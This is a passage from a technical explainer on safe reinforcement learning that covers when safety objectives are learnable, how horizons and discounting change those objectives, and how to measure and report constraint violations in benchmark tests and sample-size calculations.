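*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) settles the question for a much larger class of goals, those written in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL is a formal language for statements about a whole run, such as "always stay out of the lane" or "eventually reach the dock". The paper proves that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it.

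"Stay out of the lane for 100 steps" is finitary. "Always stay out of the lane" is not, because a violation can disprove it but no finite run can confirm it. "Eventually reach the dock" is not finitary either, because arrival confirms it but no finite run can disprove it. The result holds even if the agent can sample any action from any state without having to get there first, so the obstacle isn't poor exploration.

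They also calculate how many samples an agent needs in a pair of environments similar to the pump. Each of two actions has the same small probability q of ending a wait. One action leads to the target and the other to a trap, and the agent doesn't know which is which. To keep the chance of a bad final policy at or below β, the number of samples must satisfy

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\beta)}{\log(1-q)}.$$

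With β = 5% and q = one in a million, the required number is about 2.3 million. This is lower than the 3 million for the pump because an agent that has seen nothing can still guess right half the time. As q approaches zero, the required number grows without limit.

Yang and colleagues tested several existing algorithms on this problem, with q between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples the algorithms needed for a 90% chance of finding a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as q fell. A designer who doesn't know q therefore can't tell from the number of samples alone whether training has gone on long enough.

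A later paper by the same three researchers, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023), explains why discounted and finite-horizon objectives avoid the problem. It proves that an objective is learnable if, for any tolerance, there is a step after which nothing can change a run's score by more than that tolerance. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, everything after step 1,000 adds at most 0.0043. Under an infinite-horizon safety specification, two runs can be identical for a million steps and still score 1 and 0, because one of them violates the specification at the next step. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for learnability.

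An expected-cost specification can also fail this test. If the agent incurs an undiscounted cost of 1 only when it first enters the unsafe set, its expected cost over an infinite horizon equals the violation probability and is just as hard to learn.

| Objective | Can an algorithm have the guarantee? | Does it rank policies by their violation probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted cost, infinite horizon | yes | not always |
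| Violation probability, fixed horizon | yes | yes, up to the horizon |
| Violation probability, infinite horizon | no | yes |
| Long-run average with a flag | no | yes |

A designer who wants an agent to stay safe forever must therefore choose between a learnable objective that can favour the wrong policy and the right objective with no guarantee of learning it. Each alternative below weakens either the objective or the guarantee, or assumes something about the environment.

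### Fixing the horizon

The simplest way to make the specification learnable is to state how long the agent must stay safe, such as one shift or the machine's service life. Yang and colleagues prove that finitary goals are learnable. They convert these goals to total reward over a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms already exist.

With a horizon, the pump's agent no longer has to detect every possible risk. If the designer accepts a failure probability within one percentage point of the lowest possible, then over 1,000 steps any setting with a risk below about one in 100,000 per step is acceptable. The agent only has to test enough to catch larger risks. The table gives the number of test steps needed for 95% confidence when the agent knows that one setting is safe but doesn't know how risky the other is.

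| Horizon (steps) | Failure probability at one in a million per step | Test steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 30 million |
| 1 million | 63% | 300 million |
| Infinite | 100% | no fixed number is enough |

The agent needs about 300 test steps for each step of the horizon, so a specification with a very long horizon can be learned in theory but may require too many test steps to be practical. The specification also does not cover anything after the last step of the horizon, so a policy that destroys the pump at step 1,001 still meets a 1,000-step specification.

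### Assuming that no transition is too rare

A specification over an infinite horizon can be learned from samples if the designer knows a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. For example, if any setting that can fail does so at least once in a million steps on average, 3 million steps without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that a setting never fails. Some existing PAC algorithms use such a bound.

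The guarantee depends on the bound being correct. If the designer assumes one in a million and the true figure is one in a billion, the agent will almost certainly classify the risky setting as safe. A bound may be easy to justify for a card game or a communication protocol with known error rates, but it is much harder to justify for a robot outdoors, where nobody has a list of everything that could go wrong.

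Other methods assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible, even if not their probabilities. That would solve the pump problem, because the designer would know which setting can fail. A weaker option, which Yang and colleagues call a "best-effort" guarantee, is for the algorithm to report how close to optimal it can show its policy to be within a time limit. With too little data, the reported gap from optimal can be 1, which guarantees nothing.

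### Discounting inside the logic

The 2023 paper by Alur and colleagues keeps the language of LTL but discounts its time operators. Under "always stay safe", a run whose first violation comes at step k scores

$$1-\lambda^k,$$

where λ is a discount factor below 1, and a run with no violation scores 1. For this one goal, the score equals a discounted reward of 1 − λ per step until the first violation, so it has the same weakness as other discounted objectives. With λ = 0.99, the certain crash at step 500 from the section on budgets scores 0.993.

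Discounted LTL is PAC-learnable because the agent can ignore the distant future. With a discount factor of λ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, events after step 459 hardly matter. The algorithm in the proof plans for that many steps and records every relevant fact at each one. Even a single yes-or-no fact gives up to 2^459 possible histories, so the proof establishes the guarantee but doesn't provide a practical algorithm. If every operator has the same discount factor, the specification can be converted to discounted reward much more compactly, and ordinary algorithms can use the result. If the discount factors differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory.

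The logic is more useful for goals with several parts, but discounting can distort how those parts combine. The score for "reach the dock and never enter the lane" is the lower of λⁿ, where n is the step at which the agent reaches the dock, and 1 − λ^k, where k is the step at which it first enters the lane.

| Run | Dock score | Lane score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the dock at step 10, enters the lane at step 100 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
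| Reaches the dock at step 100, never enters the lane | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 |

The first run scores higher than the second, even though it violates the original specification and the second satisfies it. Designers using discounted LTL should check such cases, because the formula looks almost the same as its undiscounted version.

### Accepting convergence in the limit

The last option is to require only that the agent eventually gets it right, without fixing the number of samples in advance. In 2021, Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem whether any algorithm could do this for all LTL goals. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) credit Le and colleagues (2024) with the first such result and prove a stronger one.

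Their algorithm learns to reach a target, and they point out that other LTL goals, including safety, can be converted to that form. At each stage k, the algorithm assumes that every nonzero transition probability is at least 1/2^k, gathers enough data for a PAC guarantee under that assumption, and computes a policy. It also halves its tolerance and its allowed chance of error at each stage.

The assumption is wrong at first, but it becomes true once 1/2^k falls below the smallest nonzero transition probability. For a one-in-a-million failure, that happens at stage 20. The algorithm considers only policies that choose one fixed action in each state. There are finitely many of these, so there is always a gap between the best policies and the next best. Once the tolerance later falls below that gap, any policy within the tolerance of optimal must be exactly optimal.

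Each stage can go wrong by chance, but the allowed probabilities of error have a finite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many stages go wrong with probability 1, so every policy after some stage is optimal. Ordinary convergence is weaker, because the policies may keep getting closer to the optimum without ever reaching it.

The algorithm's output doesn't show when that stage has come. If the pump's failure probability is one in a billion, the assumption becomes true only at stage 30, so a designer who stops at stage 25 has no guarantee. Each stage can also require an enormous number of runs, because Palasamudram and colleagues base that number on a cautious lower bound on the chance that a single run includes the rarest transition. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10% random exploration, stage 20 would need more than 10^73 runs.

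Their implementation makes practical adjustments and does much better. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies settled at a median of stage 2. On one, a resource-sharing problem, the upper and lower bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16, so the agent had a good policy long before the bounds could show it was good. At stage 2, the algorithm still assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/4. The quick results are therefore weak evidence about tasks where the best policy depends on a one-in-a-million failure.

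## Counting violations in tests

A test of a trained policy produces a log of each episode, which the designer has to condense into a few numbers. The choice of numbers can change which of two policies ranks higher.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives ten test episodes under each of two policies, D and E. An episode lasts 100 one-second steps, and each step in the forklift lane has a violation cost of 1.

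| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: unsafe steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E: unsafe steps | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| E: first unsafe step | 40 | – | 70 | 20 | – | 55 | 80 | – | 30 | 55 |

Under D, the robot enters the lane once, at step 5 of episode 7, and stays inside for 30 seconds, never more than 0.1 metres from the edge. Under E, it crosses the lane in seven episodes and reaches the middle, 1 metre from the edge.

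| Measure | D | E | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per episode | 3.0 | 1.2 | E |
| Cost per step | 0.030 | 0.012 | E |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of episodes | 30 | 3 | E |
| Share of episodes with any violation | 10% | 70% | D |
| Worst depth | 0.1 m | 1.0 m | D |
| Average time to first violation, unsafe episodes only | 5 | 50 | E |
| The same, counting a clean episode as 100 | 90.5 | 65 | D |

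The share of unsafe episodes estimates the violation probability, and the mean cost estimates the expected cost that a budget limits. The time to first violation needs the most care, because a clean episode doesn't have one. Leaving out clean episodes makes D look far worse than E, although the robot stays out of the lane in nine of D's ten episodes. Counting each clean episode as 100 steps corrects the order, but the result then depends on the episode length the tester chose.

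### Time steps and episode length

As in the earlier skimming example, halving the time step doubles the number of unsafe steps but leaves the share of unsafe episodes unchanged. D's mean cost would rise from 3 to 6, so D would exceed a limit of 5. The cost per step stays the same because the total number of steps also doubles.

The share is less stable when violations are shorter than a step. Suppose a robot crosses the edge of its lane for 0.3 seconds at a random moment in every episode, and the simulator checks the robot's position once per step. The simulator detects the violation in about 30% of episodes with one-second steps and about 60% with half-second steps. A tester can check for this by rerunning some episodes with a shorter time step.

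The share also grows with episode length, like any violation probability. If D's risk were the same in every 100-step stretch, its share would rise from 10% to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, in episodes of 1,000 steps, but its cost per step would not change.

### Ending the episode at the first violation

If a tester stops each episode at the first unsafe step, the total cost is 1 for D and 7 for E, instead of 30 and 12. The mean costs become 0.1 and 0.7, the same as the shares of unsafe episodes, so D now looks safer by both measures. The log omits the other 29 seconds that the robot would have spent in the lane under D, so the tester can't tell whether it could have got out.

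Episodes that end early for other reasons can also have a lower total cost. If a walking robot falls at step 50 and the episode ends, it can't break the speed limit after that, so a policy that often falls may have a low total cost. Readers can see this if the average episode length or the cost per step is also reported.

If a training run ends when the robot enters the lane, the robot can earn more reward by driving straight into the lane than by making its delivery. Suppose it receives a reward of −1 per step until it makes a delivery, which takes 40 steps. A successful run totals −40, but a run that ends in the lane at step 5 totals −5. The designer would have to add a penalty of more than 35 for entering the lane to make the successful run score higher.

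Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example in which this happens. An agent starts between a failure state and a position next to the goal. Each move has a reward of −1, and the episode ends at either the failure state or the goal. The agent moves in the direction it chooses 70% of the time, and from the position next to the goal it slips back 70% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.95, their formulas give the following values.

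| Direction | Expected discounted reward | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Towards failure | −1.6 | 89% |
| Towards the goal | −3.0 | 59% |

An agent that only maximises reward will head for the failure state.

A softer form of early termination has the same weakness. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) describes "constraints as terminations", which cuts off future reward with a probability that grows with the severity of the violation. The training algorithm multiplies the reward by one minus that probability and treats the episode as partly over. This discourages violations when the agent expects positive rewards, but if it expects negative ones, a violation benefits it by reducing them. *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that the Goal tasks in Safety Gymnasium can produce negative totals when the agent moves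 away from the goal. A designer who adds early termination to these tasks should therefore check for this problem.

### Violations during training and after it

A test of the finished policy doesn't show how much harm the agent caused while learning. To measure that, the designer needs the cost per training step, which is the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps. Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommended this "cost rate" alongside the finished policy's average reward and cost in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The paper introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), also emphasized agents that respect safety constraints while they train.

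Ray and colleagues prefer a rate to a total because it allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. Their limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode is a rate of 0.025. A training run of 10 million steps, the length they used for the two simpler robots, can include 250,000 unsafe steps and still meet that limit.

Averaging the violation rate over a long run can obscure early harm. If the rate is 0.1 for the first million steps and 0.01 for the next nine million, the overall rate is 0.019. This is within the target, even though early episodes averaged 100 unsafe steps. The overall rate also doesn't distinguish a steady cost from one that varies widely.

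Violation counts taken during training can differ a lot from those taken afterward. Zhang and colleagues measured the percentage of unsafe steps in both periods on six tasks. In one, a cart had to keep a pole upright without letting it swing too fast. With Recovery RL, a method in which a second policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high, 16.6% of steps were unsafe during training and 0.1% afterward. The training figure was not much better than the 20.0% for an algorithm with no safety constraint.

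Two methods can also rank differently during training and after it. In a task where a robot arm pushes a cube past an obstacle, Recovery RL had fewer unsafe steps after training (0.7%) than Feasible Actor Critic (3.5%), which learns a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. Recovery RL had more unsafe steps during training (6.2% against 4.3%), although the intervals for the training figures overlap.

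Some violations during training are hard to avoid. Ray and colleagues point out that standard model-free methods must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them if they don't store and reuse past experience.

### What the benchmarks count

In Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym experiments, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a violation never ends an episode early. The hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through. Each step has a cost of 1 if anything unsafe happens in it, even if several unsafe things happen at once.

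Safety Gymnasium, which followed Safety Gym, has the same 1,000-step limit, and researchers usually keep the budget of 25. But as Tetteh and Fleming describe, its navigation tasks add up the different kinds of violation, so a step in which the robot is inside a hazard and hits a fragile vase can have a cost of 2. The same run can therefore have a higher cost than in Safety Gym. Episodes can end before the time limit, but they evidently continue after a violation, because on one task the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 455.

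Converting the budget of 25 into a limit per step can also introduce an error. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* sets the limit per step at d(1 − γ), which suits a discounted budget. With γ = 0.99, the limit would be 0.25, ten times the 0.025 implied by an undiscounted total of 25 over 1,000 steps.

Later benchmarks kept different parts of the Safety Gym approach. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* evaluates algorithms against a cost constraint but does not cover safety during training. *GUARD* (2023) builds on both Safety Gym and the toolkit by Zhang and colleagues. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents eight tasks that run on graphics processors, which makes it practical to train each method many times. It measures the final policy's average undiscounted cost over 128 episodes and classifies the policy as safe if that average is below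 25. It also reports violations during training.

The limit of 25 means different things in different CRAX tasks. In one task, a robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever a leg that it should hold up touches the ground. In another, the cost grows with how far a foot goes into a hazard, and a fall adds a final cost. A total of 25 is 25 unsafe steps in the first task, but in the second it could come from many steps with a foot only slightly inside the hazard.

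Safety percentages can also measure different things. Tomilin and colleagues give PPO-Lagrangian a safety score of 96% because its average cost was below 25 in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty. This score is not the percentage of episodes without violations. Chen and colleagues' safety percentages for Safety Gym may count steps instead of episodes.

Some tests count unsafe episodes. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) defines its violation rate as the share of test episodes in which the agents incur any penalty for breaking a constraint, and uses 100 episodes by default. Averages of total cost are more common, even for methods designed to control something else. For example, Tetteh and Fleming mention SL-SAC, a 2026 method that trains against the worst episodes but whose published Safety Gymnasium tables give the mean.

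Results for the same algorithm can also conflict. Ray and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods roughly met the limit of 25, while CPO exceeded it on almost every task. But on Safety Gymnasium's version of the easiest navigation task, Tetteh and Fleming found that only CPO's average cost was within the limit. The tests differed in their software, how they added up costs and probably their tuning. Tetteh and Fleming also removed the randomness from each policy's actions during testing, which can change how often a robot clips a hazard. A good result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm will train policies that meet the limit elsewhere.

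### How many episodes a rare failure needs

The calculation for the pump's test steps in the previous section also works for whole episodes. A policy that fails in 1% of episodes has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, chance of passing 200 tests without a failure. To support a claim that the violation probability is below δ at 95% confidence, a clean test must be long enough that a policy with a rate of δ would pass it less than 5% of the time:

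$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\delta)}.$$

This gives 59 episodes for δ = 5%, 299 for δ = 1% and 2,995 for δ = 0.1%, or about 3 divided by the tolerated rate. At best, the 100 episodes in the multi-agent paper can support a claim that the rate is below about 3%, or below about 2.3% for the 128 in CRAX.

A test that allows failures needs more episodes. To support a violation rate below 1%, a tester needs 473 episodes if one failure is allowed and 628 if two are. Allowing some failures is often sensible, because a test that allows none rejects many acceptable policies. For example, a policy with a true violation rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 episodes without a failure.

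These numbers hold only if every episode has the same chance of a violation and the episodes are independent. Repeating the same test conditions breaks that independence. Suppose a tester runs 30 episodes on each of ten floor layouts, with a deterministic policy and simulator. The 30 episodes on each layout are identical, so the 300 clean episodes amount to ten independent tests, which support only the claim that the violation rate is below 26%. On real hardware, a worn tyre or a wet morning can affect a whole batch of runs. The test conditions also have to occur about as often as they will in use, or the estimate will apply to the wrong situations.

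The tester must also fix the number of episodes in advance. A policy that fails 1% of the time passes a 299-episode test about 5% of the time, so a developer who repeats the test 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean result to report. The same problem arises if the developer tests 20 versions of a policy, all with a 1% failure rate, and keeps one with a perfect record. Testing the chosen version on a fresh set of episodes avoids this.

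Evaluating the policy on a particular robot takes many episodes of that policy, because more episodes make the estimate more precise. They don't show how another training run would turn out, so evaluating a training method takes several training runs. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method 20 times on the easiest level of every task. The 95% interval for the final score was about ±90% of the average with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three happened to agree.

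Tail averages need large tests too. An accident that happens in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of never occurring in a 100-episode test like Tetteh and Fleming's, and if it doesn't occur, the tail average doesn't reflect it.

### Writing the test report

A report on whether a policy met its specification should include enough detail for readers to recalculate the result. The table shows an example for a warehouse robot that is allowed to enter the forklift lane in at most 1% of episodes.

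| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Horizon | 100 steps of one second; episodes continue after a violation |
| Scoring | Cost of 1 for each step in which any part of the robot is in the lane, undiscounted |
| Episodes | 1,000 with one finished policy, a number fixed in advance, with a new random layout each time |
| Share of unsafe episodes | 2 of 1,000, or 0.2%; below 0.63% at 95% confidence |
| Total cost | 46 unsafe steps, or 0.046 per episode |
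| Unsafe episodes | 31 and 15 unsafe steps; greatest depth 0.3 m |

The report should state whether the confidence limit is one-sided, as it is here and in the 299-episode rule, or the upper end of a two-sided interval. The choice can affect whether a policy passes. After 299 episodes without a violation, the upper end of the usual two-sided 95% interval is 1.2%, which is too high to show that the violation rate is below 1%.

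With only two unsafe episodes, an interval for the mean cost would be unreliable, so the tester lists the two costs individually. The average cost over the worst tenth of episodes would be only 0.46, because 98 of those 100 episodes had no violations. If the robot learned on real hardware, the report should give the violations during training separately, with the number of training steps.

Together, the total and the share also show how long the robot stayed in the lane when it entered. It spent 46 unsafe steps there over two unsafe episodes, an average of 23 seconds per episode.
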